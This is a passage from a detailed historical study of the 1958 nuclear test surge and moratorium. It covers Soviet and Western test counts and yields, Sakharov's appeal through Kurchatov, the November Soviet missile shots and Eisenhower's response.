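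American stations detected 17 of the 19 shots. In the middle of the series, Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviets had conducted nine tests since 30 September, according to the U.S. State Department's record of the meeting. The later list also shows nine tests up to 12 October. Dulles thought one of the nine might have exceeded two megatons, though the largest test on the later list yielded 1.5 megatons.

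American estimates for the biggest shots were much further off. The Office of the Historian's *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a 1959 American intelligence estimate, gives 7.5 and 6.1 megatons as the highest Soviet yields detected by then. The 7.5 megatons most likely refers to one of the R-7 shots, which the later lists put at less than half that yield. If both figures refer to the R-7 warhead, the series would have totalled about 21 megatons by American estimates.

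This is surprising, because the Air Force's detection service thought it could measure a large Soviet explosion to within 15 to 20 percent. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) includes the service's report. The later lists are more likely to be right because they draw on Russian records. If they are right, officials in Washington ended October believing the Soviet Union had achieved more than it had.

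### Sakharov's appeal

Andrei Sakharov had spent part of the year writing about the danger of fallout. The online biography *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, on sakharov.space, reports that Khrushchev personally approved one of Sakharov's articles, which a Soviet magazine for foreign readers printed that summer. The article helped Khrushchev's campaign against American testing. Then, Sakharov recalled, "orders came from Khrushchev to prepare to resume testing".

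Sakharov thought the leaders had made the decision on political grounds, without considering its technical side. He found it unacceptable and expected such a quick reversal to destroy trust in the Soviet Union on the whole subject. He also feared it would delay a test ban by several years, during which the nuclear powers might explode tens or even hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere.

Sakharov calculated that each megaton would eventually kill up to 10,000 people over 5,000 years, or 6,600 if the bomb was "clean". At those rates, the autumn series alone would kill between 85,000 and 130,000 people. His estimates depend on the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. The American Institute of Physics notes that most of his Soviet colleagues considered testing practically safe. Sakharov accepted that his estimates might be too high, but he still thought the number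 of victims colossal.

In September he took five proposals to Igor Kurchatov, whom he regarded as the only person with a chance of influencing Khrushchev. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces the passage from his memoirs. He wanted the Soviet Union to:

- refrain from testing for at least a year after Khrushchev's announcement, which meant until the end of March 1959
- redesign the devices due for testing so that the military could, in principle, deploy them without tests
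- give up the rule that it must test every device before adopting it
- invest heavily in computers, so that calculation could replace some tests
- develop experiments that would imitate parts of an explosion without a full-scale test

Besides a delay, Sakharov wanted the weapons laboratories to prepare for a future without tests, and he proposed a way for them to keep working. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies matches his ideas with parts of the later American programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without exploding them.

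Sakharov's plan would have been much harder to carry out in 1958. Even the American laboratories lacked the computing power to make full use of their test data. American experience with untested weapons was also mixed. The XW-38 missile warhead entered the stockpile without a test of its own, but the Polaris warhead went to sea with a safety wire that later made many of them unreliable. Redesigning weapons as he proposed would probably have meant staying close to devices that had already worked and accepting heavier or less efficient weapons.

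#### Kurchatov's trip to Yalta

The two men talked for about an hour on a bench outside Kurchatov's cottage at his institute in Moscow. Kurchatov broadly agreed with the ideas. He had been ill and his doctors restricted his work, but he said that if they let him, he would fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, and present them to him.

Kurchatov went to Yalta, but Khrushchev found the proposals unacceptable. Sakharov did not know exactly what was said. He heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and never trusted Kurchatov again. Kurchatov died about a year and a half later.

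Sakharov puts the conversation in September and the tests "a couple of months later", but the first shots came on 30 September. The conversation can hardly have taken place much earlier, because he mentions that the Americans and British had spoken of a one-year halt, which probably refers to their offers of 22 August. He most likely misremembered the interval, in which case Kurchatov reached Khrushchev only days or weeks before the first shot, when the devices were nearly ready.

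Sakharov, who had tried to stop the tests, later wrote that they were "a great success and important from a technical point of view". He had no reason to exaggerate their value, so this is good evidence that the designers learned something useful, though it does not show that they needed to learn it that autumn.

#### Khrushchev's story of a petition

Khrushchev gives a different account in an extract from his memoirs in TIME. He recalls that Sakharov telephoned him "a day or two before the resumption" of hydrogen bomb tests with a petition to cancel the coming explosion and all further testing. Khrushchev refused, telling Sakharov that the Soviet Union had already stopped testing on its own and had asked the Americans to do the same, but the Americans had kept testing.

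He gives no year. His argument fits September 1958, when American crews were still testing, but not the summer of 1961, when the United States had not tested for more than two and a half years. However, Sakharov does not mention a telephone call in 1958, and he says he relied on Kurchatov because he had no influence of his own.

Sakharov did confront Khrushchev directly in 1961, but in different circumstances. At a Kremlin meeting on 10 July, seven weeks before testing resumed, he handed Khrushchev a note opposing the resumption, and Khrushchev rebuked him at dinner for half an hour or more. The call might also date from September 1962, when Sakharov tried desperately to prevent one test that he considered useless, although by then the Soviet Union had been testing for a year.

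Khrushchev probably combined two or more of these episodes. The reasoning he gives seems to fit 1958, but the personal clash dates from 1961 or 1962. His story is therefore weak evidence for what happened before the tests of 30 September, and Sakharov's account of Kurchatov's trip is better evidence.

### Matching the Western tests

The Soviet government began making its public case a month before it resumed testing. In the *Pravda* interview that Arkadev sent to the United Nations, Khrushchev said that the Americans had fired more than 30 shots between 28 April and 26 July. This was accurate, since all but the last four shots of Hardtack I had taken place by then. He accused the Western governments of using the Soviet suspension to gain a military advantage, and asked whether Soviet leaders could rightly ignore their country's security. He did not say how many tests the Soviet Union might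 conduct in reply.

After the tests had begun, Gromyko gave a more specific reason. The Federation of American Scientists reported that he thought Soviet security required as many tests as the United States and Britain had fired "over the whole period of tests". Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times* took this to mean the period since 31 March. He counted at least 43 Western tests in that period by 9 October, but the true number was already more than 50. A Soviet statement circulated by the United Nations put the American share alone at "some fifty", which was also too low. The three Argus shots were still secret, and the Americans had probably not announced all their small shots in Nevada.

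The full count from the Soviet suspension to the start of the halt was:

| Series | Shots | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Hardtack I | 35 | 35.6 megatons |
| Argus | 3 | A few kilotons |
| Hardtack II | 37 | 46 kilotons |
| Grapple Y | 1 | 3 megatons |
| Grapple Z | 4 | 2 megatons |
| All Western tests | 80 | 41 megatons |
| Soviet tests | 19 | 12.9 megatons |

The imbalance Soviet officials complained about was therefore real, and larger than they said. But even with the two November shots, the Soviet Union fired only 21, about a quarter of the Western number. At October's pace, it would have needed another 12 weeks to catch up, until about the middle of January. If Gromyko meant all tests since 1945, the Soviet Union had no realistic chance of catching up, because the United States alone had fired more than twice as many.

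The claim was still more than a slogan for foreign audiences. According to a report by Liu Xiao, the Chinese ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko told him privately on 28 October that the Soviet Union would, if necessary, propose a five-year halt on condition that it could first carry out as many tests as the West had since 31 March (Wilson Center, 1958). The Soviet leaders had agreed on this fallback but did not want to make it public yet. In 1961 Khrushchev told his scientists that the Soviet Union could not allow itself to test less than the United States, according to sakharov.space.

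Soviet leaders probably believed that matching the number of US tests mattered, or at least thought they could use the idea in bargaining, but in 1958 they did not believe it strongly enough to keep testing until they had caught up.

### What the CIA expected a halt to cost

The CIA's paper of 18 March, *Impact of a September 1958 Nuclear Test Moratorium on Soviet Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, assessed what the Soviet Union would lose if it could not test that autumn. It became an appendix to the report of Hans Bethe's panel. Three days later the Defense Department accepted as reasonable the CIA's forecast and a parallel one for American weapons, in a memorandum that survives among the papers of the Atomic Energy Commission.

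Censors withheld all 16 pages of the CIA appendix when the State Department published the papers attached to the panel's report. Sands and colleagues had access to the appendix and cite its account of earlier Soviet tests, including three for naval weapons. Readers have to piece together its forecast from the panel's report, which drew on the appendix for the Soviet side.

The panel's forecast that Soviet warheads would meet most major needs by the end of 1958 assumed that Soviet testing would continue. According to the National Security Council's text of the report, without further tests the Soviets would have neither the lighter warheads nor a bomb of about 20 megatons. A powerful 1,000-pound warhead, for example, would need a successful test in 1958. A halt would also "seriously" impair further work on megaton weapons, except for gains from improving the primaries.

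The 1959 intelligence estimate shows how much of this the Soviet Union had dealt with by the time it stopped:

| Type of weapon | Panel's view in March 1958 | American estimate in 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large bombs | No 20-megaton bomb without more tests | Nothing above 7.5 megatons tested |
| Small battlefield weapons | Soviet designers needed to make full use of boosting | Many low-yield shots, but no device lighter than about 200 pounds |
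| Economical weapons | Soviet designers might take longer than the Americans | Large hydrogen weapons still used a great deal of costly material |
| Clean weapons | Perhaps of little interest to the Soviet Union | One full-scale experiment, on 20 October |

The last entry is a little awkward for Soviet propaganda, since Soviet crews seem to have tested a "clean" bomb the year after Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write against the American one.

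Like the Americans, the Soviet designers thus reached the halt with several gaps. They spent most of October on megaton warheads for missiles. These were among the weapons a halt would have affected most, because a country cannot secretly explode a three-megaton warhead in the atmosphere, while a laboratory can still learn something about small devices from contained experiments. Neither American document gives the weights of the October devices, so it is unclear whether any of them was the light, powerful warhead that worried the panel.

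In 1959 American analysts judged that, despite the remaining gaps, the Soviet Union had enough types of weapon for its basic needs and no "overriding" technical reason to resume testing. Soviet delegates at Geneva had, however, admitted informally that their military was pressing for more tests. The analysts also doubted that the Soviets would stockpile new designs without testing them. The rule against doing so, which Sakharov had wanted to abolish, apparently survived.

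### Why the Soviet Union resumed

Technical need explains what the crews tested better than why they tested in October. The missile warheads were important, and Sakharov considered the results valuable. But the R-12 and R-13 warheads had already produced large yields in the spring, and he proposed ways to deploy the remaining devices without tests. If he was right that the leaders decided without regard to the technical side, then others made the decision to test and the designers planned what to test. He was not neutral about that decision, however, and may have underestimated how strongly the military wanted proven warheads.

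The Western tests gave Khrushchev a grievance and an excuse to resume testing. His decree of 31 March left him free to resume as soon as others tested, and they tested within a month. American analysts had predicted in December 1957 that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test during a halt, it would withdraw openly and make false accusations against the West. It did withdraw openly in the autumn of 1958, but its main accusation was true. If the West had stopped testing in the spring, Khrushchev would have found it much harder to resume, and he might not have done so.

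The Western tests do not explain the timing. Soviet crews could have answered Hardtack I in May or June if they had devices ready. Preparation probably accounted for part of the delay. Sakharov describes Khrushchev's order as a response to the Western refusal to stop, so the crews had at most about six months from the order to the first shot. This casts doubt on Khrushchev's statement in August that a new series took a year to prepare, unless some work had continued during the suspension.

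The crews may also have been keeping to their usual season, as they had tested at Novaya Zemlya in September and October 1957. A Soviet series in autumn 1958 was therefore likely once the spring suspension had failed, whether or not Eisenhower offered a halt.

The timing of the series is the best evidence that the date of the talks mattered. Testing began a month after the Soviet Union agreed to talks that would open on 31 October, was fastest in the final week, and stopped at Novaya Zemlya six days before the talks. An American intelligence official had correctly warned in early September that Khrushchev seemed to be planning tests before the talks. Still, the pace was not unusual, since Soviet crews had fired ten shots in ten days in March.

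The date also made Sakharov's request much harder to grant. Waiting until the following April would normally have delayed the designers by about six months, but in September 1958 they could not know whether anyone would be testing in April. If Khrushchev had agreed to wait, the Soviet Union might have entered the halt without the October tests of its R-7 warhead and without knowing when it could hold them. He would probably have approved an autumn series anyway, but the approaching halt gave him a strong reason not to postpone it.

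## The Soviet tests of 1 and 3 November and the accusations that followed

Soviet crews paused for six days after the last shot at Novaya Zemlya, then launched two missiles with live nuclear warheads on 1 and 3 November. The Americans and British had already stopped testing. Eisenhower said the launches released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he kept the American halt in place. The Soviet Union, which had never agreed to stop on 31 October, also stopped testing after the second launch.

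### Two missiles over Kazakhstan

Both missiles took off from Kapustin Yar, a missile range near the lower Volga, and flew roughly 170 kilometres east. Each warhead exploded 12 kilometres above the steppe of western Kazakhstan with a yield of about 10 kilotons. Together the two explosions released less than one six-hundredth of the energy of the autumn shots at Novaya Zemlya.

Lists of Soviet tests class both shots as effects tests, not trials of a new warhead, and the missile, the R-5M, was already in service. The lists also count them as high-altitude shots, though the American shots Orange and Teak had burst several times higher. Bombers of the time flew at around 12 kilometres, so the Soviet military may have wanted the data for air defence, but this is a guess.

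These are the only Soviet shots of 1958 listed as missile launches.

### What Moscow had and had not accepted

The Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1958) had accepted 31 October as the date for talks on a permanent ban, but not for a halt in testing. On the night of 30 October, Moscow openly rejected the one-year halt. *Soviet Government Will Not Stop Testing Nuclear Weapons Today* (1958), an Associated Press report in The Harvard Crimson, adds that Washington responded by promising to keep its own halt for a year unless the Russians tested again. When the Geneva talks opened, the delegates therefore knew that two of the three powers had promised to stop testing and that the Soviet Union had refused.

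Soviet officials objected that the Western offer was too small. On 31 October the Soviet delegation sent the United Nations the *Statement by the USSR Government on the Question of the Cessation*, which described the great hopes that people everywhere had for the talks. The Soviet government demanded an immediate and permanent end to testing everywhere, and warned that any further delay would create new obstacles to an agreement. According to Time's *The Atom*, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, also called for the three powers to stop testing at once and for good, and wanted to discuss inspection later.

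The Soviets argued that they did not need to settle inspection first, because the Conference of Experts had agreed that monitoring was feasible. As evidence, they cited their own record of detecting American tests. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviets had listed 32 American tests in the Pacific up to 26 July, which was more than the United States had announced and only one more than the true number.

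Soviet allies also attacked the terms for extending the halt beyond a year, which required progress on other arms control measures. The Bulgarian delegate to the United Nations asked who would judge whether there had been enough progress, and assumed it would be the Americans and the British. His objection was reasonable, because Eisenhower's offer had left that judgement to the United States.

Western delegates answered that a ban without agreed controls would be worthless. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, called it "a mere paper prohibition". The British delegate, Noble, argued that no country could feel any safer until it was sure the others were keeping their promises.

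Moscow also complained that the West had kept testing until the last moment. This was true, since the United States fired four shots on 30 October. But the Soviets had demanded an immediate halt, and they could have had one on 31 October by stopping too. It would have been temporary, but they could have kept arguing for a permanent one in Geneva.

Instead, the Soviet delegate in New York, Valerian Zorin, announced that the Soviet Union would keep testing until it had roughly matched the Western tests of 1958, Time reported. The Soviet government was thus asking for an immediate and permanent halt while reserving the right to keep testing if it did not get one.

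### The vote in New York

Eisenhower later accused the Soviet Union of testing "in the face of" a General Assembly resolution, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October | The United States fires its last shots; Moscow rejects the one-year halt |
| 31 October | Talks open in Geneva and the American and British halt begins |
| 1 November | First Soviet missile shot |
| 3 November | Second Soviet missile shot |
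| 4 November | The General Assembly votes |
| 5 November | Eisenhower's aides consider the evidence of the Soviet shots conclusive |
| 7 November | Eisenhower accuses the Soviet Union |

The Assembly voted on 4 November, the day after the last shot, so the Soviet Union did not defy its resolution with either test. The session opened at 3 p.m. and soon broke off for 40 minutes because the Spanish-speaking delegates had not received the texts in Spanish. The Assembly then heard many speeches before voting.

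The Assembly's main resolution urged the negotiating powers to seek an early agreement under effective international control and not to test while the talks continued. It passed by 49 votes to nine, with 22 abstentions, according to the record of the session, the UN General Assembly's *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958). The Soviet Union and its allies cast all nine votes against. The official entry for the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Question of disarmament* (1959), confirms the date of adoption.

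The vote was expected, because a committee had debated disarmament for three weeks and had already approved the resolution. Soviet leaders must have known by the second shot that the Assembly would probably ask them to stop. But they did not intend to support the request, and nothing suggests that they hurried to fire before the vote.

India and 13 other countries proposed a different text, and the Soviet Union voted for it. The text called on the three powers to stop testing at once and not to resume until they had agreed on controls, so the ban would continue even if the talks failed. The Indian delegate argued that the Assembly should urge the conference to succeed rather than plan for its failure. He added that if the talks dragged on, a new disarmament commission of all 81 member states could take up the question. Later in the session, Lodge called an indefinite suspension without agreed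 controls "totally impractical and highly dangerous". The Assembly rejected the Indian text by 41 votes to 27, with 13 abstentions.

The two sides also blamed each other for failing to find a compromise. India and Yugoslavia had tried to draft a text acceptable to everyone. The Ukrainian delegate blamed the Americans and British for not promising to interpret it as halting tests until an agreement was reached, whatever happened in Geneva. According to the UN General Assembly record of the committee's debate, Zorin had disputed the American account of these private talks and called the Indian one very accurate.

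After the vote, Zorin predicted that the main resolution would "have no practical effect". He said his delegation's vote for the Indian text had shown the Soviet Union's determination to end nuclear tests once and for all. He accused the Americans of using pressure to pass their resolution, and Lodge replied that there was not a "scintilla of proof" for this.

Lodge emphasised that the United States had stopped testing the previous Friday and appealed to the Soviet Union to join it. He did not mention the Soviet missile shots, although doing so could have embarrassed Zorin badly. He may not have known about them yet, or he may have had instructions to keep quiet.

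### How Washington broke the news

Eisenhower's aides met him on the morning of 5 November to prepare for a press conference. According to *Notes on Pre-Press Conference Briefing* (1958), the "public line" was to deny having evidence that the Russians had fired at least two shots since 31 October, "although in fact the evidence does seem conclusive".

The aides did not record how the United States detected the shots. Burr and Montford list the main detection methods the Conference of Experts had studied that summer: sampling the air for debris and recording sound waves, earth tremors and electromagnetic signals. A small explosion 12 kilometres up hardly shakes the ground, and its debris may take days to drift within reach of foreign aircraft. The White House knew of the second shot within about two days, so the first evidence was most likely a sound wave or an electromagnetic signal.

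It is unclear why the government delayed the announcement. Officials may have wanted to confirm the measurements or see whether the Soviets would fire again. The AEC had announced the Soviet tests by 7 November, when Eisenhower issued his statement.

### Eisenhower's statement of 7 November

Eisenhower's main charge was accurate. He said that the Soviet Union, after testing intensively in the Arctic until late October, had continued to test "at another location" during the Geneva talks. He contrasted this with the United States, which had stopped on 31 October with its series unfinished, presumably a reference to Adams.

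Eisenhower's claim about the General Assembly was misleading. He wrote that the Soviet Union "is continuing its nuclear testing in the face of" the resolution, but both shots came before the vote. He may have expected more tests, given the pace of Soviet testing in October, but the Soviet Union did not go on to breach the resolution.

Eisenhower then declared that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He could have said the same when the Soviets resumed testing on 30 September, but he objected only to the tests after 31 October. In practice, this held the Soviet Union to a date it had never accepted.

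Eisenhower claimed the right to test but announced that the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being". He said he understood that Britain would do the same and hoped that the Soviet Union would follow. If it did not "shortly" renounce testing too, he said, the United States would have to "reconsider its position".

Eisenhower deliberately kept the threat vague. He did not set a deadline or say that the United States would resume testing. He also left himself free to decide what would count as a Soviet renunciation, so he could accept an absence of Soviet tests without demanding a formal promise.

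### Who wanted to resume

Dulles had publicly prepared for a much tougher response. By 28 October he had told a press conference that the United States would plan to resume testing if the Soviets continued after 31 October. That same day he warned Thomas Murray, a former AEC commissioner who was going to the talks, that the Soviets seemed to be re-examining their position and that the Americans could not afford to appear divided.

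They were in fact divided. John McCone, the AEC chairman, told reporters that week that a halt "would delay and probably prevent" the development of the "clean" weapons he considered essential for defence. Time noted that he had long argued this in private. The Defense Department also opposed a lasting halt and, Burr and Montford write, "constantly pressed" for a return to testing.

Not everyone in the weapons programme wanted to resume testing in the first week of November. Bradbury at Los Alamos had just asked for a rest, and his laboratory had little ready to fire. Livermore had a much better reason to do so, since it still needed to fire Adams.

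### Why the president held back

Eisenhower's statement gave two reasons: he hoped the Soviet Union would stop testing, and he wanted to keep negotiating. Other records from his administration suggest he had further reasons.

One of Eisenhower's concerns was America's reputation. Burr and Montford quote him telling the National Security Council in 1954 that the United States could put the Russians "on the spot" by accepting a moratorium, and complaining that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Dulles had a similar worry in 1958. According to the U.S. Department of State's summary, he warned that without a radical step, the United States would be acting alone as a militaristic nation, "without friends and allies".

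By this reasoning, the two Soviet shots helped the United States politically, because for once the Soviet Union was testing while the United States was not. If Eisenhower had resumed testing at once, he would have lost this advantage and taken much of the blame for ending the halt, even though the Soviets had fired first.

Resuming tests would also have disrupted diplomacy. The test-ban talks were only a week old, and technicians were due to meet in Geneva on 10 November for a second conference, on how to guard against surprise attack. Eisenhower's aides regarded that conference as the Soviet answer to his "open skies" proposal, under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Eisenhower also hoped that test-ban inspectors would help open up Soviet society.

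The military case for an immediate reply was weak. Two 10-kiloton effects shots did not noticeably change the balance of power after a year in which the three countries had fired more than a hundred shots. The laboratories also had plenty of data to study. The Adams test of a device for Polaris would have been useful, but a single shot would have ended the American halt as surely as a new series.

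More tests in Nevada would also have been unpopular at home. At the briefing on 5 November, an aide reported that he had dealt with the mayor of Los Angeles, who had "put out the fire" over the fallout. Eisenhower's party had just lost heavily in the congressional elections. He mentioned neither matter in his statement, so it is uncertain how much they influenced him.

### Why the Soviets tested after 31 October

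The best-supported explanation is that Soviet leaders did not think the date applied to them, and so did not see the two shots as breaking a promise. They had accepted it only as the date for the talks, and they rejected the Western halt the night before it began. In late October Gromyko had also told the Chinese ambassador, the Wilson Center's source, that Moscow had again instructed its delegate in New York to keep opposing the Western position.

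This explains why the crews were free to test in November, but not why they fired only two small shots. A late schedule would account for both. The effects tests needed missiles, a different site and instruments to record the explosions, so the people preparing them may have been working separately from the crews at Novaya Zemlya. The shots were two days apart and used the same type of missile, at the same height and with about the same yield, which suggests the crews planned them as a pair. Once they had fired both, the autumn programme was probably complete.

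Such work can easily fall behind schedule, as Teak did that summer. But no account of the Soviet preparations has come to light, so a delay at Kapustin Yar is a guess. The crews could equally have planned from the start to fire in early November.

If the schedule did slip, the Soviet leaders could have cancelled the shots, as Starbird cancelled Adams, but they would have had less reason to. Eisenhower had publicly promised to stop testing when the talks opened, while Khrushchev had made no such promise and could expect only a quarrel over propaganda if the shots went ahead.

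The shots are less likely to have been a deliberate signal. Zorin had threatened to test until the Soviet Union reached rough parity, and two shots during the first days of the talks would have shown that he meant it. The Soviets also knew that the Americans would probably detect the shots, because each side now monitored the other's tests. But the shots were small and took place far from the usual sites. If Soviet leaders had wanted to show that they would insist on parity, they would hardly have stopped immediately afterwards, still far short of the Western total.

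A weaker version of this idea is more plausible. Soviet leaders may have seen some advantage in showing that they would not stop on a date chosen by Washington, and so had no reason to hurry or cancel the tests. But this motive is not needed to explain their public statements or the way they tested.

### Why the halt held

The halt survived partly because no agreement defined what would break it. If the three powers had signed a treaty that took effect on 31 October, the Soviet tests would have clearly violated it within a week, and Eisenhower would have found them harder to overlook. Without a treaty, he could protest and wait, and Soviet leaders could stop testing without admitting wrongdoing or accepting the Western terms.

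Neither side gave up much by waiting for the first few months, because both had just finished large series and needed time to prepare others. Time's October article *The Atom* put the American preparation time for a full-scale series at 18 months, half a year longer than Khrushchev's figure. A government that wanted to resume large-scale testing therefore had to begin preparing long before it announced anything, and it could do so without breaking the halt.

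Neither side could easily hide a test in the atmosphere. Within days, the Americans had detected two fairly small shots over the Soviet interior, and the Soviets had counted the American Pacific tests almost exactly. Small underground tests were much harder to detect. The Defense Department used the seismic records from Hardtack II to argue that monitors could detect underground explosions reliably only from about 20 kilotons, rather than the five that the experts had estimated in Geneva. Burr and Montford note that this estimate later proved too pessimistic, but at the time it gave opponents of the halt a strong argument.

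By January 1959 these records had split the administration. McCone wanted to ban only atmospheric tests. Dulles thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept the necessary controls. He wanted to keep the new data secret and let Moscow take the blame if the talks failed. Eisenhower still wanted a ban on all tests and believed that the negotiators could design a workable inspection system.

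The British also wanted the talks to continue. Macmillan faced an election and public concern about fallout, and he pressed Eisenhower to reach some kind of agreement. In April 1959 the new secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the American delegation that if the Soviets rejected both a full ban and a ban in stages, it should end the conference and announce that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere on its own.

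The United States also dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, which made a quick return to testing harder. Khrushchev's military was pressing him to resume testing too, and the Soviet Union ended the halt in September 1961.

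## How much of the 1958 surge the deadline caused

The United States conducted almost twice as many tests in 1958 as it had planned in January. The coming halt explains most of the difference, although many of the extra tests would probably have taken place later without it. The halt explains less of the Soviet increase, and probably little of the energy the American tests released.

### The cases compared

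| Series | Shots | Yield | Planned before officials expected a halt? | Enlarged because of it? | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, January to March | 15 | 3.4 megatons | Unknown | Unknown | R-12 and R-13 warheads, fired again that autumn |
| Hardtack I | 35 | 35.6 megatons | Mostly: about 25 shots | Yes, by up to 10 shots | Better lightweight hydrogen warheads |
| Grapple Y and Z | 5 | 5 megatons | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear, but American designs reduced the need |
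| Argus | 3 | A few kilotons | No | No, but fired early because of it | Nothing known |
| Hardtack II | 37 | 46 kilotons | Partly: about 12 shots | Yes, by up to 25 shots | Adams, and a safe XW-54 |
| Soviet, 30 September to 25 October | 19 | 12.9 megatons | Unknown, but in the usual season | Unknown | A 20-megaton bomb and very light weapons |
| Soviet, 1 and 3 November | 2 | 20 kilotons | Unknown | No sign of it | Nothing known |

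Two safety tests in Nevada early in the year bring the American total to 77 and the total for all three countries to 118.

The American plans are the easiest to trace. According to an Atomic Energy Commission planning paper, Strauss told Eisenhower on 2 August 1957 to expect about 25 shots in the Pacific. The number was still 25 in January 1958.

Hardtack II was the largest series of 1958 by number of shots, but it supplied less than a thousandth of the energy released by that year's nuclear tests. The number of tests and their energy therefore have to be considered separately.

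### Yearly counts

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Energy released in the atmosphere, all countries (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 22.9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 56.8 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 (French tests) |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 86.5 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 170.4 |

The counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). It lists 34 Soviet tests in 1958 rather than 36, apparently because it omits two March shots with little or no yield. The energy figures come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, which the UN's radiation committee published in 2000.

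If the three countries had kept up their 1957 rate from 1958 to 1960, they would have fired 165 tests. They fired 116, about 30 percent fewer. The United States fired 77 instead of 96, the Soviet Union 34 instead of 48, and Britain five instead of 21. By this measure, the two years without tests prevented more tests than the surge added.

The result for energy is the opposite. Three years at the 1957 rate would have released about 29 megatons, but the 1958 tests alone released nearly twice that.

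Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Tests over three years | Megatons over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 alone | 165 | 29 |
| Average of 1956 and 1957 | 132 | 49 |
| Average of 1955 to 1957 | 112 | 35 |
| Average of 1954 to 1957 | 96 | 62 |
| Actual total, 1958 to 1960 | 116 | 57 |

With 1957 as the baseline, the countries conducted fewer tests than expected but released more energy. Both results reverse when the baseline is the average of 1954 to 1957.

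The energy baseline depends heavily on which year is used, because the United States fired its large devices in the Pacific mainly in even years and tested small ones in Nevada in odd years. According to the UN committee's list, American tests released 20.8 megatons in 1956 but only about 0.35 in 1957. The actual American total of 35.7 megatons is about 35 times the one megaton or so that three years like 1957 would have produced, but 43 percent below the 62 megatons from three years like 1956.

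The average of 1956 and 1957 is the fairest of these baselines because it covers one year of US testing in the Pacific and one in Nevada. Compared with that average, the countries fired 12 percent fewer tests over the three years but released 16 percent more energy, so they fitted almost three years of testing into ten months.

This assumes that testing would have stayed level, but it had more than doubled between 1955 and 1957. At the same rate of growth, the three countries would have conducted about 83 tests in 1958 and 400 over three years. The laboratories could hardly have analysed that many, but assuming even modest growth makes the halt look like a much larger reduction in testing.

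The reduction did not last. From 1958 to 1962 the three countries conducted 362 tests, compared with the 275 they would have conducted at the 1957 rate. The Soviet Union conducted nearly all its 1961 tests in the nine weeks after it ended the halt. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the American record of 96 tests in 1962 partly to another expected deadline, a permanent ban on atmospheric testing.

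### Measuring against the January plan

The AEC's plans are a better baseline for the United States than any earlier year. In January 1958 the AEC planned about 25 shots in the Pacific, about four underground weapons tests in Nevada and about ten safety tests. That makes 39, or up to 42 with the contingent shots and the demonstration for the United Nations. If American testing had kept growing as it had from 1955 to 1957, the 1958 total would have been about 43.

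The total then rose in stages:

| Date | American tests planned or already fired for 1958 |
|---|---|
| January | About 39 |
| Mid-June, including Argus | About 54 |
| 29 August | Up to 56 |
| 30 October | 77 |

American crews thus fired about 38 more tests than the AEC had planned in January. That difference probably overstates the effect of the halt. As McCone reminded Eisenhower in August, the January plans allowed for safety tests "as needed" throughout the year, so the figure of ten was an estimate rather than a limit. If every safety test in Nevada counts as planned, the excess falls to about 28. Failures in the Pacific would have led to some of those tests even if nobody had expected a halt.

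### Early, extra and lost tests

The table below divides the American tests using the lower January figure of 39.

| Effect of the halt | American tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None: they would have taken place in 1958 anyway | About 39 | Most of Hardtack I |
| Brought forward | At least 17, probably | Argus, and repeats of failed Nevada tests |
| Would otherwise never have been fired | At most 21, probably far fewer | Perhaps some low-yield devices in Nevada |
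| Lost or postponed | Roughly 40 to 60 | Adams, and the series planned for spring 1959 |

The 17 tests brought forward are the three Argus shots and about 14 Nevada shots that followed the failure of a similar device. Without the deadline, the designers would probably have run most of the Nevada shots in 1959, because they still needed weapons that worked. But they might have needed fewer shots if they had first had time to study the failures, as Libby argued in June.

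The other 21 are the ten shots added to Hardtack I and about 11 in Nevada. The AEC justified the Pacific additions largely as follow-ups to disappointing results, so many of them were probably also tests moved forward from later dates. Los Alamos's part in Hardtack II looks more like extra testing, since the laboratory fired 18 shots even though its director had been in no great hurry to test. Some of those shots might not have been worth firing in a normal year.

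Livermore's practice of firing several versions of a device without waiting for results is weaker evidence of extra tests. According to the Bethe panel's report to the National Security Council, the laboratories were already planning in March to test "models of different degrees of conservatism" where they seriously doubted that a Hardtack design would work. They would therefore have fired some of these alternatives even without a deadline, though probably not so close together.

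The figure for lost tests is based on the assumption that the United States would have continued to conduct about 40 tests a year, or about 80 in 1959 and 1960 combined. The net loss would be about 42 if crews had brought forward all 38 of the additional tests, and about 63 if they had brought forward only 17.

Many of these tests were only postponed. Project Gnome, the peaceful explosion in salt, went ahead after testing resumed, and crews tested the Davy Crockett again in 1962. Other tests became unnecessary when designers found a substitute, as with the XW-38 missile warhead.

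### Before the announcement

Officials had added about 15 of the 38 tests before Eisenhower announced his offer on 22 August. Between April and June, they added the ten Pacific shots, the three Argus shots and about two in Nevada.

According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower had been reluctant to oppose the AEC over a test ban, and the question had reached a stalemate. The outlook changed that spring because his science advisers began making a serious case that a ban was possible and worthwhile, and the Soviet suspension put Washington under great political pressure. Within weeks the AEC's commissioners were approving shots they might have refused in January, well before Eisenhower's "tack on" remark of 10 July.

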